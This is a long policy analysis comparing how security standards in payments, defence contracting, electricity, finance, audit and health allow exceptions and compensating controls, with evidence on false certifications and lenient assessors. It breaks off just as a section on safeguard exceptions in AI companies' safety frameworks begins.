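An enduring exception is a system for which full compliance isn't feasible. Examples include medical devices, test equipment and industrial controllers. The contractor describes the exception and any mitigations in its security plan, but doesn't need a plan to fix it. Under the scoring rules in the eCFR, the requirement counts as met.

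So the same fault can get very different treatment. A contractor has 180 days to fix an ordinary office server that can't lock out password guessers, but may never have to do anything more about an industrial controller with the same fault. The difference is reasonable when a fix exists only for the server. But the words "any mitigations" do not require the gateway to be as good as a lockout, or require a gateway at all. A PCI DSS assessor would have to ask for much more.

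A contractor that does have an equally effective substitute can instead ask the department's chief information officer to accept it, in writing and through its contracting officer. If the chief information officer accepts it, the assessor treats the requirement as met. The incentives are a little odd, because a contractor that wants to prove its substitute is equivalent needs a decision from the Pentagon, while one that says compliance is not feasible only has to convince an assessor.

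At present it may not even have to do that. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) set out a plan to introduce CMMC in four phases over three years. Phase 2, due on 10 November 2026, would have required many contractors to have outside assessments, but the department suspended it in July. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that government research had suggested the policy would drive many businesses out of defense work.

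Phase 1 remains in force, so the department can still require contractors to assess themselves (Alspach, *CMMC*, 2026). SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that by September the department was working through more than 1,100 responses to a request for comments, and that over half of the respondents supported the pause. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the reform task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps.

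The suspension weakens the 180-day limit without changing its wording, because in a self-assessment the contractor also carries out the closeout assessment. It therefore decides for itself whether it has finished in time, although a senior official has to affirm the result and the government can check it.

### Electricity: exceptions that last as long as the equipment

The best numbers on long-lasting exceptions come from the North American power grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's security standards, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve them. In 2008 FERC approved the first full set and told NERC to create a procedure for technical feasibility exceptions, so that utilities would not have to scrap working equipment early just because it could not meet the new standards.

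FERC attached demanding conditions to exceptions. A utility had to take steps to reduce the risk, produce a remediation plan, and either set a timeline for ending the exception or justify not having a timeline. It had to review regularly whether it still needed the exception. Its senior managers and the regional body that oversees it both had to approve the request. The substitute measures had to achieve a comparable level of security.

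According to NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Wide-Area Analysis of Technical Feasibility Exceptions* (2024), once an exception is approved, the regional body that audits the utility checks the substitute measure instead of the original requirement, by interviewing experts and sampling evidence. The utility therefore knows before the audit that it is compliant, whereas a merchant with a PCI DSS compensating control finds out whether it is compliant only when its assessor arrives.

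On 30 June 2024, 329 exceptions were in force, covering 11,051 pieces of equipment. Ninety-four utilities and other companies held them, about a third of the 270 with systems important enough to qualify. The table, which adds up NERC's regional figures, shows what the exceptions were for.

| What the equipment could not do | Exceptions in force |
|---|---|
| Limit failed logins or raise an alert about them | 140 |
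| Enforce regular password changes | 68 |
| Keep security logs for 90 days | 52 |
| Make users prove who they are | 30 |
| Close network ports that it does not need | 27 |
| Other | 12 |

Almost three-quarters of the exceptions concern logins and passwords, so the controller that can't lock anyone out is the most typical case. Verizon's clients also used compensating controls most often for logins and passwords a decade earlier.

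The reasons look sounder than those in the payment-card data. Utilities justified 294 of the 329 by saying that compliance was not technically possible, and another 29 by saying that it was operationally infeasible. Only three rested on excessive cost, whereas about one in eight of Verizon's constraints concerned money or other resources. Advance approval may discourage weak excuses. Utilities may also have learned which reason to give, since "not technically possible" can describe a device that the owner could readily replace.

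It is harder to tell how strictly the regional bodies judge the substitutes. They turned down seven requests in the year to June 2024, two for new exceptions and five for amendments. Three requests listed the wrong number of devices, two came from utilities that did not need an exception, one went to the wrong regional body, and one was rejected by accident. NERC gives no example of a substitute that was too weak. Reviewers may well have asked for improvements before deciding, as PCI DSS assessors do, but the published record does not show this.

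Most of the substitutes also consist largely of measures utilities must already take under related standards, such as isolating networks and guarding buildings. The "above and beyond" test in PCI DSS would exclude some of these. NERC's task force, which includes experts from every regional body, concluded that the exceptions give security comparable to strict compliance and have not harmed the reliability of the grid. This conclusion is some evidence in their favor, but the same bodies approved the exceptions.

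#### How many end?

In the year to June 2024, utilities ended 44 exceptions, mostly because they had replaced old equipment with devices that could comply, and the regional bodies approved 31 new ones. The total should have fallen by 13, but NERC reports 329 in both years, possibly because its database handles exceptions with pending amendments badly. The number of companies with exceptions also barely changed, from 95 in 2022 to 94 in 2024.

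If 44 of the 329 exceptions end each year and the total stays steady, the average exception lasts roughly seven and a half years. That is a long time for something that was supposed to come with a timeline. Only four of the 329 had an expiry date. FERC's condition allowed a utility to justify having no timeline, and utilities seem to have done so for nearly all of the exceptions.

FERC wanted to spare equipment with years of useful life left, and most exceptions end when that equipment is retired, so it would be unfair to call this a plain failure. But the remediation plan appears to do little to limit the exceptions beyond that.

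Changing the standards made a much bigger difference. NERC reports that exceptions fell significantly when utilities moved to version 5 of its security standards, which FERC approved in 2013. Rewriting a requirement, as the PCI Security Standards Council did with its password rules, can end many exceptions at once, although it does so by requiring less.

#### What will replace them

NERC considers the procedure more trouble than it is worth now that less old equipment remains. It proposed dropping the procedure and adding the words "per system capability" to the requirements themselves. A utility whose device cannot do what a requirement calls for would then choose an equally effective measure on its own, keep a record of it, and show that to auditors if asked.

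FERC approved the change on 19 March 2026 but disliked the loss of oversight. *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) directs NERC to write clear criteria for using the exception, make utilities report each use, and send FERC a yearly summary. It does not require approval in advance.

The new exception is narrower because it accepts only the limits of the system as grounds, and no longer excessive cost, safety or conflicting laws. That should make little difference, since 294 of the current exceptions already rest on technical impossibility. The new exception is also wider, as it applies to six requirements that did not have the old exception, along with nine that did. The requirement for a remediation plan ends with the old procedure.

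The old exceptions will continue until the new standards start in 2028. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the start date as 1 April. FERC's formula seems to give 1 July instead, the first day of the first quarter that is 24 months after the order took effect on 26 May 2026. Utilities can switch earlier, on one of three dates, the first of which fell in late November 2026.

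### Finance: the company's own security chief

New York's Department of Financial Services regulates state-licensed banks, insurers and other financial companies. Its cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR 500, lets each company's chief information security officer (CISO) decide on compensating controls.

The regulation allows compensating controls only for certain requirements. One is multi-factor authentication for anyone who accesses a company's information systems. The CISO may approve "reasonably equivalent or more secure" controls in its place, in writing, and must review them at least once a year. Another is the encryption of stored personal and business information. The company must first determine that encryption is infeasible, and the CISO must review both that finding and the substitute every year. The largest companies have a few more such options, such as for the requirement to use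 software that monitors computers for attacks.

A company can leave stored data unencrypted only if a constraint prevents encryption, but it can replace multi-factor authentication if the CISO merely thinks another control is as good. The authentication rule is closer to the customized approach in PCI DSS, but it doesn't require a controls matrix or an outside assessor.

The obvious weakness is that the CISO judges a gap in a program he runs, and he may owe his job to the executives who would have to pay for the encryption. But he has to sign the decision. He and the company's most senior executive also sign a yearly statement to the state that the company materially complied with the regulation. If it did not, they have to identify the sections it failed to meet and either give a timeline for fixing the failures or confirm that they have been fixed.

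An approved and adequate compensating control lets them sign the first kind of statement. They don't need a remediation plan, and the approval can last as long as the CISO keeps renewing it. The regulator may not see the reasoning unless it examines the company or investigates a breach.

In 2023, New York also withdrew one exception from its 2017 regulation, which had let companies use compensating controls when they could not encrypt data sent over outside networks. It kept the exception for stored data. The payment-card figures include no compensating controls for data in transit, which suggests that the change was safe. A regulator that withdraws each exception once companies no longer have a valid reason for it does not have to argue with each company about whether its constraint still exists.

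### Audit: a substitute that does not erase the deficiency

Auditors of companies listed in the United States use the term "compensating control" for a similar idea with a different result. They follow AS 2201, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard on controls over financial reporting, to find out whether a company would catch serious errors in its accounts.

Suppose a small listed company has one bookkeeper who can both add suppliers to the payment system and pay them. She could invent a supplier and send it money. The usual control is to give the two jobs to different people, but the company has too few staff, so the finance director reviews the payments every month instead.

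The auditor has to decide how severe the missing control is. It is a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that the company would fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement, roughly one big enough to matter to investors. It is a significant deficiency if it is less severe but still deserves the attention of the people who oversee the company's reporting. Anything less severe is an ordinary deficiency.

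The finance director's review can move the problem down this scale only if it is precise enough to catch a misstatement that could be material. Suppose errors above $1 million would be material for this company. If he looks only at payments over $2 million, the review is not precise enough. It is also not precise enough if he ignores unexplained differences of less than $100,000 a month, because the bookkeeper could take almost $1.2 million in a year without his noticing. The auditor also has to test that he does the review.

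Even if the compensating control works perfectly, the deficiency remains, because one person can still create and pay suppliers. The auditor has to report it to management in writing, and also to the audit committee if it is a significant deficiency. But the company avoids a material weakness, which would require the auditor to state publicly that the company's controls are not effective.

AS 2201 offers a useful alternative to the yes-or-no result in PCI DSS. The auditor only needs to claim that a monthly review is good enough to keep a particular kind of harm unlikely, not that it is as good as giving the jobs to separate people. AS 2201 also has a familiar measure of harm, money in the accounts. "Precise enough to catch a $1 million error" is easier to test than PCI DSS's "a similar level of defense".

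The auditor's standard sets no deadline for fixing a deficiency, so a small company could have the same one every year. The auditor would at least keep reporting it in letters.

### Health: "addressable" requirements

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, divides its detailed specifications into "required" and "addressable" ones. Hospitals, insurers and their suppliers must carry out the required ones. They must also carry out an addressable one, such as encrypting stored records, if they assess it as reasonable and appropriate in their own environment. If they decide it is not, they must document why and use an equivalent alternative if that is reasonable and appropriate.

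The second "if" allows a clinic to leave an old scanner's images as they are and still comply, provided it has good enough reasons on file for deciding that encrypting them is unreasonable and that every alternative is too. No other exception in this comparison that covers a whole class of ordinary requirements so openly allows an organization to do nothing.

The grounds are also broad, since the organization may consider its size and complexity, its technical abilities, the likelihood and seriousness of the risk, and the cost of the measure. Cost alone is not supposed to excuse an organization, but it is an accepted factor, whereas PCI DSS assessors argue about whether to consider it at all.

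Nobody outside the organization approves the decision, and it has no expiry date. The organization has to review its security measures from time to time and keep the documents for six years. The government would normally see them only in an investigation or audit.

The Department of Health and Human Services proposed to end this arrangement in January 2025 because it was concerned that some organizations treated "addressable" as "optional". Under the proposal, nearly all specifications would become required, with a few named exceptions. For example, an organization could leave data unencrypted on equipment that does not support encryption if it had a written plan to move the data, within a reasonable time, to equipment that does. Other exceptions would cover emergencies and certain older medical devices. In most of these cases the organization would also have to put compensating controls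 in place, have its security official approve them, and review them at least once a year.

The proposal would bring HIPAA much closer to PCI DSS and make it stricter on remediation plans, though "within a reasonable time" is a much looser deadline than 180 days. Hospitals strongly opposed the proposal, mainly over its cost, and the department had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025. Its regulatory agenda that year listed May 2026 as the target. The addressable test applies until a final rule replaces it.

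### Which designs keep an exception temporary?

The table compares the main routes. "Closed" means that the organization can treat the requirement as satisfied.

| Route | What justifies it | Who approves it | Does it expire? | Remediation plan? | Does the gap count as closed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS compensating control | Legitimate, documented constraint | Assessor; acquirer may object | No, but yearly review | No | Yes |
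| NIST compensating control | Reason the original control could not be used | Authorizing official | No fixed date | No | Yes |
| FedRAMP operational requirement (older process) | A fix would harm the service | Agency's authorizing official | No fixed date | Stays on the plan | No |
| FedRAMP accepted vulnerability (2026 rules) | Provider's decision, or its failure to fix the flaw in time | Provider applies the label | No fixed date | Not part of the definition | No |
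| CMMC remediation plan | Score of at least 0.8 and only minor gaps | Set by rule | Yes, 180 days | Yes | Conditionally |
| CMMC temporary deficiency | Fixable problem that arose after compliance | Assessor, or contractor in a self-assessment | No standard duration | Yes, without a fixed end date | Yes |
| CMMC enduring exception | Compliance not feasible | Assessor, or contractor in a self-assessment | No | No | Yes |
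| NERC technical feasibility exception | Mostly technical impossibility | Senior managers and regional body | Rarely | Yes, in principle | Yes |
| NERC "per system capability" | Limits of the system | Nobody in advance | No | No | Yes |
| New York, stored data | Encryption infeasible | Company's CISO | No, but yearly review | No | Yes |
| New York, authentication | CISO's view that the substitute is equivalent | Company's CISO | No, but yearly review | No | Yes |
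| AS 2201 compensating control | No reason needed | Auditor judges the effect | No | No | No, but less severe |
| HIPAA addressable specification | Not reasonable and appropriate | The organization | No | No | Yes |

On paper, the CMMC remediation plan is the best protection against a temporary exception becoming permanent. The contractor loses its status on a known date unless it shows that it has finished the remediation, so it has a reason not to delay. In most of the other systems, an exception continues until somebody acts to end it, and that may be the person who asked for it. FedRAMP's March 2027 deadline works like the CMMC plan but applies to a single rule change.

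There is little evidence yet that these deadlines hold. The Defense Department began to put CMMC requirements into contracts only in November 2025, and eight months later it suspended the phase that would have brought in outside assessors on a large scale. The most useful figures would be how many contractors with conditional status finished within 180 days and how many lost that status. It would also help to know how many moved a difficult item from the remediation plan to the list of enduring exceptions, which has no deadline.

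The evidence from the electricity sector is stronger, and it mostly shows what fails. Most of NERC's exceptions had no end date, even though they required outside approval and a remediation plan. If a rule lets organizations justify having no deadline, most will do so.

Outside approval had other benefits. The requests mostly cited technical limits, and FERC can find out how many exceptions exist, which requirements cause them and what ends them. Nobody can find this out for New York's compensating controls or HIPAA's addressable specifications, because companies keep those decisions in their own files. FERC evidently valued the information, since it gave up advance approval in 2026 but insisted on reports.

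Yearly review, the method used in PCI DSS and New York, has the least evidence to support it. Neither Verizon's data nor anything New York publishes shows how often a review ended a compensating control. An old controller could pass review every year, like the mainframe in Verizon's example.

A hard 180-day deadline would also force the owner of a controller with 15 years of life left to buy an expensive replacement or go without the contract, even though the gateway might have been perfectly safe. That is a good reason to have a category for permanent exceptions, as CMMC does. It would be safer if the owner had to show that the gateway was about as good as a lockout, as PCI DSS requires, and if someone else decided which category the controller belonged in.

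## What evidence is there of abuse?

Very little published evidence concerns compensating controls directly. No regulator, court or researcher seems to have documented a company passing a PCI DSS assessment with a substitute it knew to be worthless. The available evidence is about related problems. Governments have penalized companies for certifying compliance when they had neither a required security measure nor an approved equivalent. Some businesses have passed payment-card assessments or scans they should have failed. Assessors and other practitioners also complain about the substitutes companies propose. The government cases are the best documented, but none involves PCI DSS.

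### Companies that had neither the measure nor an equivalent

The closest cases come from New York. Under the state's cybersecurity rule, a financial company can truthfully certify compliance only if it has multi-factor authentication or an equivalent that its security chief has approved in writing.

National Securities Corporation, a brokerage and insurance firm, agreed in April 2021 to pay the New York Department of Financial Services $3 million. Attackers had broken into its employees' and brokers' accounts four times between 2018 and 2020, in one case taking $400,000 of clients' money. The firm did not have multi-factor authentication on email for all users until 14 August 2020, according to Akin Gump's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Millions of Dollars in Penalties* (2021). The firm's security chief had not approved any equivalent controls in writing, so its certification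 for 2018 was false, according to the regulator's press release, reprinted in Dissent's *Brokerage firm agrees to $3 mln deal* (2021).

The firm in this case may have tried to use a substitute. Debevoise's *Effective Access Controls, Timely Breach Notification and Other Takeaways* (2021) notes that the firm appears to have had some controls meant to reduce the risk from the missing authentication, but that the regulator considered them insufficient. It is hard to tell how weak they were, because under the rule even an excellent substitute would have failed without the written approval.

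The firm may also have misunderstood the rule. BCLP's *NYDFS Imposes Heavy Fine and Adopts Expansive View of Multi-Factor Authentication Requirements* (2021) argues that the regulator's interpretation was not evident from the text and that the regulator had not made it public before. If so, a company could have wrongly certified compliance in good faith.

A month later, two related insurers, First Unum and Paul Revere, agreed to pay $1.8 million. They did not fully introduce multi-factor authentication for email until August 2019, had no approved equivalent, and falsely certified compliance for 2018, according to Paul, Weiss' *NYDFS Fines First Unum and Paul Revere Insurance Companies $1.8 Million* (2021). First Unum suffered another breach in October 2019 because a configuration error let attackers bypass the new authentication.

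Later cases look more like carelessness than deceit. Healthplex, a dental insurance administrator, moved its email to a new system in 2021 and failed to turn on multi-factor authentication for people who logged in through a web browser. An attacker tricked one employee into giving up a password and got into an inbox with more than 100,000 emails. *You've Got Mail* (Charfoos, Reed and colleagues, 2025) reports that Healthplex paid $2 million and had certified full compliance every year from 2018 to 2022. The authentication gap could have made only the later certifications inaccurate, but the company also had no policy for deleting old data.

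In the latest settlements, on 19 November 2026, the mortgage company Mr. Cooper agreed to pay $4.75 million and its new owner, Rocket, agreed to pay $2 million. *Rocket Mortgage agrees to pay New York $6.75M in cybersecurity penalties* (LaMantia, 2026) describes six email break-ins at Rocket. In three, a software migration had left accounts without multi-factor authentication. In the other three, the authentication worked, but employees approved the attacker's login request. The article doesn't mention a false certification or a claim that a substitute control was in place.

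Federal law is harsher on false statements by government contractors. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment, and whistleblowers can get a share. Mayer Brown (2026) describes a defense contractor that paid $4.6 million in March 2025 to settle a whistleblower's allegations that it lacked required controls, used noncompliant cloud services, and submitted false security scores. This case is much harder to explain as a misunderstanding because, according to the Justice Department, the contractor, MORSECORP, reported a score of 104 out of 110 in 2021, learned from a consultant in July 2022 that the real score was −142, and did not correct the reported score until June 2023.

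LOGZONE, a Navy supplier, agreed to pay $507,144 in June 2026. It had given itself a perfect score of 110, but a government audit in 2024 produced a negative score, according to National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). Another National Law Review article, apparently about the same case, puts the audited score at −170 on a scale that starts at −203. That is 280 points below what the company claimed, on a scale that spans 313. A disagreement about whether a few substitute controls were good enough could not produce a gap that large.

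The cases in the table have little to do with substitutes. The table also includes Honeywell Aerospace, the subject of Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement*.

| Company | Settled | Amount | What was missing | Was a substitute at issue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Securities | April 2021 | $3 million | Multi-factor authentication for some users | Possibly; the regulator found its other controls insufficient |
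| First Unum and Paul Revere | May 2021 | $1.8 million | Multi-factor authentication for some users | No approved equivalent |
| MORSECORP | March 2025 | $4.6 million | Required controls and compliant cloud services | None reported |
| Healthplex | August 2025 | $2 million | Multi-factor authentication for browser logins | None reported |
| LOGZONE | June 2026 | $507,144 | Required controls | None reported |
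| Honeywell Aerospace | September 2026 | $2,042,518 | Controls required by a defense contract | None reported |
| Mr. Cooper and Rocket | November 2026 | $6.75 million | Multi-factor authentication, among other safeguards | None reported |

The False Claims Act settlements resolved allegations that no court ruled on. The New York cases mostly followed breaches or examinations, so they can't show how common false certification is among companies that nobody has investigated.

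Companies have sometimes certified security they didn't have, even to a government that can punish them. Payment-card merchants probably face less risk of punishment. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, found no direct legal consequence for lying on a self-assessment questionnaire, although a card brand might fine the merchant after a breach. The lack of similar cases about PCI DSS is therefore weak evidence that merchants are honest.

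### Companies that passed when they should have failed

The best-known dispute over a payment-card assessment involves CardSystems Solutions, which processed card payments for merchants. In 2004 a security company, Savvis, certified it under Visa's own security program, a forerunner of PCI DSS. The following year CardSystems disclosed a breach that had exposed about 40 million card accounts. It had been storing unencrypted card data that the rules prohibited it from keeping.

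Merrick Bank, an acquirer that had relied on the certification, sued Savvis in 2008 and put its losses at about $16 million. It argued that a competent assessor would have found the stored data. The case apparently ended without a public ruling on whether Savvis had been negligent, so it is not evidence that the assessment was corrupt.

#### The deliberately flawed shop

Rahaman and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on payment-card certification by testing the services that scan merchants' websites over the internet for known flaws. These scans are often the only outside check on merchants that assess themselves.

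The researchers built a working online shop and planted 35 flaws in it. A scanner could detect 29 of them from outside, and the merchant would have to fix 26 of those to pass. No external scan could detect the other six, such as storing card numbers in plain text.

They then ordered scans from six services as an ordinary customer would. Four of the services were on the PCI Security Standards Council's approved list. After each scan, the researchers fixed only what the service required and ordered another scan, until the shop passed.

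All six services certified the shop while it still had serious flaws.

| Service | Council-approved? | Flaws detected, of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed | Of those, detected but not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 (shared technology) | Yes | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| Scanner 6 | No | 16 | 20 | 7 |
| Scanner 3 | No | 7 | 25 | 4 |

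Some of these failures were technical. None of the services noticed that the shop sent customers' login details unencrypted, and they missed most of the flaws in the shop's own code. Their traffic suggests that they looked for such flaws, but these are hard to detect automatically, and several general-purpose website scanners did little better.

The flaws that a service found and then excused are more troubling. All six services saw that the shop's database was open to the internet, which should have been an automatic failure, but only two made the researchers fix it. The other four reported it as minor and issued the certificate. Rahaman and colleagues point out that a scanning company may make more money if its scans are easy to pass. That would explain the leniency, but so would a badly chosen severity setting, and we can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

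The researchers also ran 17 harmless checks on 1,203 real websites that took card payments, and 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them. That figure depends heavily on one flaw, since 63% of the sites loaded scripts from elsewhere without checking that nobody had altered them. More alarming flaws were rarer. For example, 14% did not force sensitive traffic onto an encrypted connection, and 5% exposed their database to the internet. Still, 43% of the sites had two or more disqualifying flaws, so the scripts were not the only problem.

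The researchers assumed that most of these websites had passed a scan, because their acquirers would normally require one. If some had not, their acquirers had let them operate anyway.

None of this tests how a QSA judges a compensating control. The scans were automatic, and the researchers did not study on-site assessments, which would have required an assessor firm's cooperation. A person who can inspect the firewall and question the staff should catch much that a scanner misses. But the experiment shows that the Council's approval of a service doesn't guarantee that its certificates are reliable.

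#### Was any breached company compliant?

Verizon defended the standard in 2015 by claiming that none of the companies its forensic team had investigated after a breach in the previous 10 years had been fully compliant when the breach occurred.

Rahaman and colleagues say Target was marked compliant before attackers stole 40 million card numbers in 2013. If Verizon's claim is right, companies like Target either let their security lapse after passing or should never have passed. The claim does not show which, but lapses are common enough to explain many of these cases.

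Full compliance is also rare among companies that have not been breached, but this can't be the whole explanation. If 20% of companies were compliant, as in Verizon's interim data for 2014, and attackers chose their victims regardless of compliance, the chance of finding no compliant company in 20 investigations would be about 1%.

Hindsight probably explains much of the rest. An ordinary assessor checks a sample of systems without knowing which of them an attacker will choose, but a forensic investigator knows which server the attacker used and can examine it until she finds a missing update or an ignored alert. An equally thorough search would probably find some failure in most companies that nobody has attacked.

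Heartland Payment Systems passed its assessment in 2008, but after it disclosed an enormous breach in January 2009, Visa removed it from the list of compliant companies. Heartland may well have deserved that. But if a breach is itself a reason to reconsider whether a company was compliant, few breached companies will still count as compliant.

The problem is worse for compensating controls, because they must provide a "similar level of defense". Suppose a retailer isolates a server that it cannot patch, and an attacker gets through the isolation and takes over the server. An investigator would naturally conclude that the isolation was inadequate and that the retailer was never compliant. If the attacker had instead used an unknown flaw to take over a fully patched server, nobody would say that the patches had failed to meet the requirement. To compare the two fairly, investigators would have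 to judge the compensating control on what was known before the attack.

A better version of Verizon's study would apply the same forensic scrutiny to similar companies that had not been breached. Without that comparison, the claim is only weak evidence that assessors and their clients do their jobs properly.

### What practitioners complain about

Branden Williams, an experienced assessor, co-wrote the book on PCI compliance that contains O'Reilly's chapter on compensating controls. The chapter introduces them as often misunderstood. Assessors evidently see enough bad proposals to joke about them, since one section is headed "Funny controls you didn't design".

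Stories about laughable proposals are weak evidence of abuse. An assessor who laughs at a proposal has presumably rejected it, as the system intends. People also tend to remember and repeat the funny examples. A plausible substitute that offers slightly too little protection would do more harm, because an assessor might accept it.

Verizon's warnings about neglected controls, and those from SecureTrust's assessor about colleagues who write their clients' worksheets, are probably more informative. The Council's staff also probably ruled out customer convenience and poor planning as constraints because people were using them as excuses.

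None of these people gave numbers. Their complaints make it likely that weak substitutes sometimes get through, but would fit equally well whether one in 100 substitutes is weak or one in three.

### The company under assessment pays the assessor

Assessors have a reason to be lenient, because the organization being assessed chooses and pays their firm and can hire another one next year. If an assessor rejects a compensating control, the client may have to spend a lot of money or report that it doesn't comply. Accepting a weak one will probably do no harm, and if it does, other people will suffer most of it.

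The rule that an assessor may not assess her own design doesn't address this incentive, because she may still want to keep the client even if she had no part in the design.

The best evidence on how much such an incentive matters comes from pollution audits. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. The state required certain industrial plants to hire a private auditor every year, and each plant chose and paid its own.

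The experiment covered 473 plants. For 233 of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed the system in several ways:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant no longer controlled the money.
- Independent engineers went back to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

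The remaining plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

Audits under the old system missed most violations of the limit for particulates. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, whereas independent measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

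Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more honestly under the new one. These firms could measure pollution correctly when they had a reason to, so it is hard to blame the misreporting on a few bad auditors.

#### How far does this carry over?

In both systems the client picks the auditor, and an auditor known for strictness could lose business. Gujarat also licensed its auditors, but this was evidently not enough to keep them honest.

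But there are reasons not to expect a gap as large as the one between 7% and 59% among QSAs. Gujarat's auditors often charged less than a proper audit would have cost, so many could hardly have done the work honestly. A QSA firm at the top of the market charges far more, has a reputation to protect with acquirers and card brands, and could face a lawsuit like Merrick's.

The researchers also changed several things at once, so most of the improvement might have come from the repeat measurements rather than from the change in who paid. If so, PCI DSS could keep its commercial assessors and just check more of their work.

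The most important difference is probably that an assessor's judgement can't be checked by measurement. A pollution auditor who writes down 140 when the instrument reads 200 knows he is lying, and somebody else can repeat the measurement. An assessor who decides that an isolated network is about as good as a security update may honestly believe it. The lack of a measurement could make her less likely to cheat outright, but it also makes leniency much easier to hide, perhaps even from herself.

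So the experiment is good evidence that client-paid assessment can fail badly, and fairly good evidence that it makes assessors more lenient. The experiment provides almost no information about how often QSAs accept bad compensating controls.

A card brand could find out by copying part of the design. It could choose 200 compensating controls at random from last year's reports and pay different assessors to examine them, without revealing the original verdicts. The original assessors accepted all 200, so the number the second group rejected would help show how often assessors accept controls they shouldn't. Some rejections would reflect ordinary disagreement, so the brand would also need to know how often two centrally paid assessors disagree about the same control.

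#### An inquiry without published findings

The US government began looking into this in March 2016, when the Federal Trade Commission ordered nine assessor firms to explain how they measure compliance with PCI DSS. It asked how assessors and their clients interact, which would include the client's part in deciding whether a compensating control is good enough. It also asked for a limited set of example assessments and for details of the other services the firms sold, such as forensic investigations.

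The commission's questions were sensible, because a firm that sells a client several services has more to lose by failing that client in an assessment, and example reports would have let the commission see how assessors justified their decisions. The nine firms included PricewaterhouseCoopers, Mandiant and Verizon, which is the source of most of the public data on compensating controls.

The commission said that it would use the answers to study the state of PCI DSS assessments. More than 10 years later, it does not seem to have published any findings. This does not show whether it found problems, since agencies drop studies for many reasons, including changes of leadership. The commission may still have better evidence on this question than anyone outside the industry.

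### How good is the defense?

Defenders of compensating controls can point out that these controls are an inconvenient way to cheat, because they need fresh evidence every year and rarely save effort. A dishonest merchant that assesses itself could avoid that work by marking the requirement "In Place".

The government cases fit this argument quite well, and suggest that outright liars prefer falsely claiming compliance to inventing an elaborate substitute. LOGZONE and MORSECORP reported high scores, and the New York companies certified that they complied, apparently without an approved equivalent.

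The argument is weaker when there is an outside assessor. If the assessor can see that the server has no updates, the merchant can't claim otherwise, and a compensating control may be the merchant's only way to pass that year. Both then have a reason to find the substitute adequate. An inadequate substitute can pass without anyone lying if the merchant is optimistic and the assessor doesn't press very hard.

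Acquirers also check compliance, and Merrick's losses show why they have good reason to take this seriously. But Rahaman and colleagues doubt that acquirers and card brands can properly examine millions of scan reports and questionnaires by hand, and concluded from their tests of live websites that this check appears weak. A member of the Council told them that acquirers and brands need efficient, automatic ways to inspect compliance reports. That was in 2019, and better software may have helped since. But it is much easier to automate a search for failed scans than an assessment of whether a worksheet describes an adequate defense.

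The Council also supervises the companies that do the checking. It told Rahaman and colleagues that it routinely warns scanning companies or removes them from its list, and that it keeps changing its test websites so the companies cannot learn the answers. The researchers thought this central supervision made better scanning a realistic goal.

Assessors are harder to supervise in this way. The Council can run every scanner against the same flawed website, but every compensating control depends on the organization using it. The Council can audit an assessor firm's files, which should expose missing evidence and careless reasoning, but a well-documented decision that was slightly too generous would be much harder to spot.

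Complaints from merchants won't provide the missing evidence either. The Council relies partly on such feedback to identify bad scanning companies, but a merchant has no reason to complain when its weak compensating control has just passed. Those most likely to suffer are the merchant's customers and their banks, who usually don't know about the control.

These safeguards probably prevent the crudest abuse, but we don't know whether they prevent ordinary leniency. Breach investigators are in a good position to find out. For each breach, they could record whether the company had used a compensating control for the requirement meant to stop that kind of attack, then compare how often this happened with how often similar companies use one for the same requirement. If 10% of companies had a compensating control for security updates, but 30% of the break-ins through known flaws happened at those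 companies, that would be a strong reason to distrust the controls. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

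## What do AI safety frameworks allow when a safeguard is not ready?

Safety frameworks mostly consist of conditional promises. If a model can do something dangerous, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon, the developer must have certain safeguards before it releases the model, and sometimes before it trains a stronger one. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. In May 2024, 16 companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish their own, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models.)

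Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not seem to use the term "compensating control" in their frameworks. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed substitutes, which it called "interim measures", but the company dropped that clause in February 2026. OpenAI can lower its requirements if a rival behaves recklessly. A European code of practice has the clearest current rule on substitutes.

AI safety frameworks mostly require results, so companies have less need for substitute controls than they do under PCI DSS. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies, found that Anthropic described its stricter safeguards as broad outcomes, without measurable procedures, and that OpenAI gave only illustrative examples. A company that has promised to be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse can use any filter that achieves this, so it doesn't need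 an exception to swap one filter for another. But this also makes it harder for outsiders to notice that a safeguard is missing.

### Anthropic's interim measures

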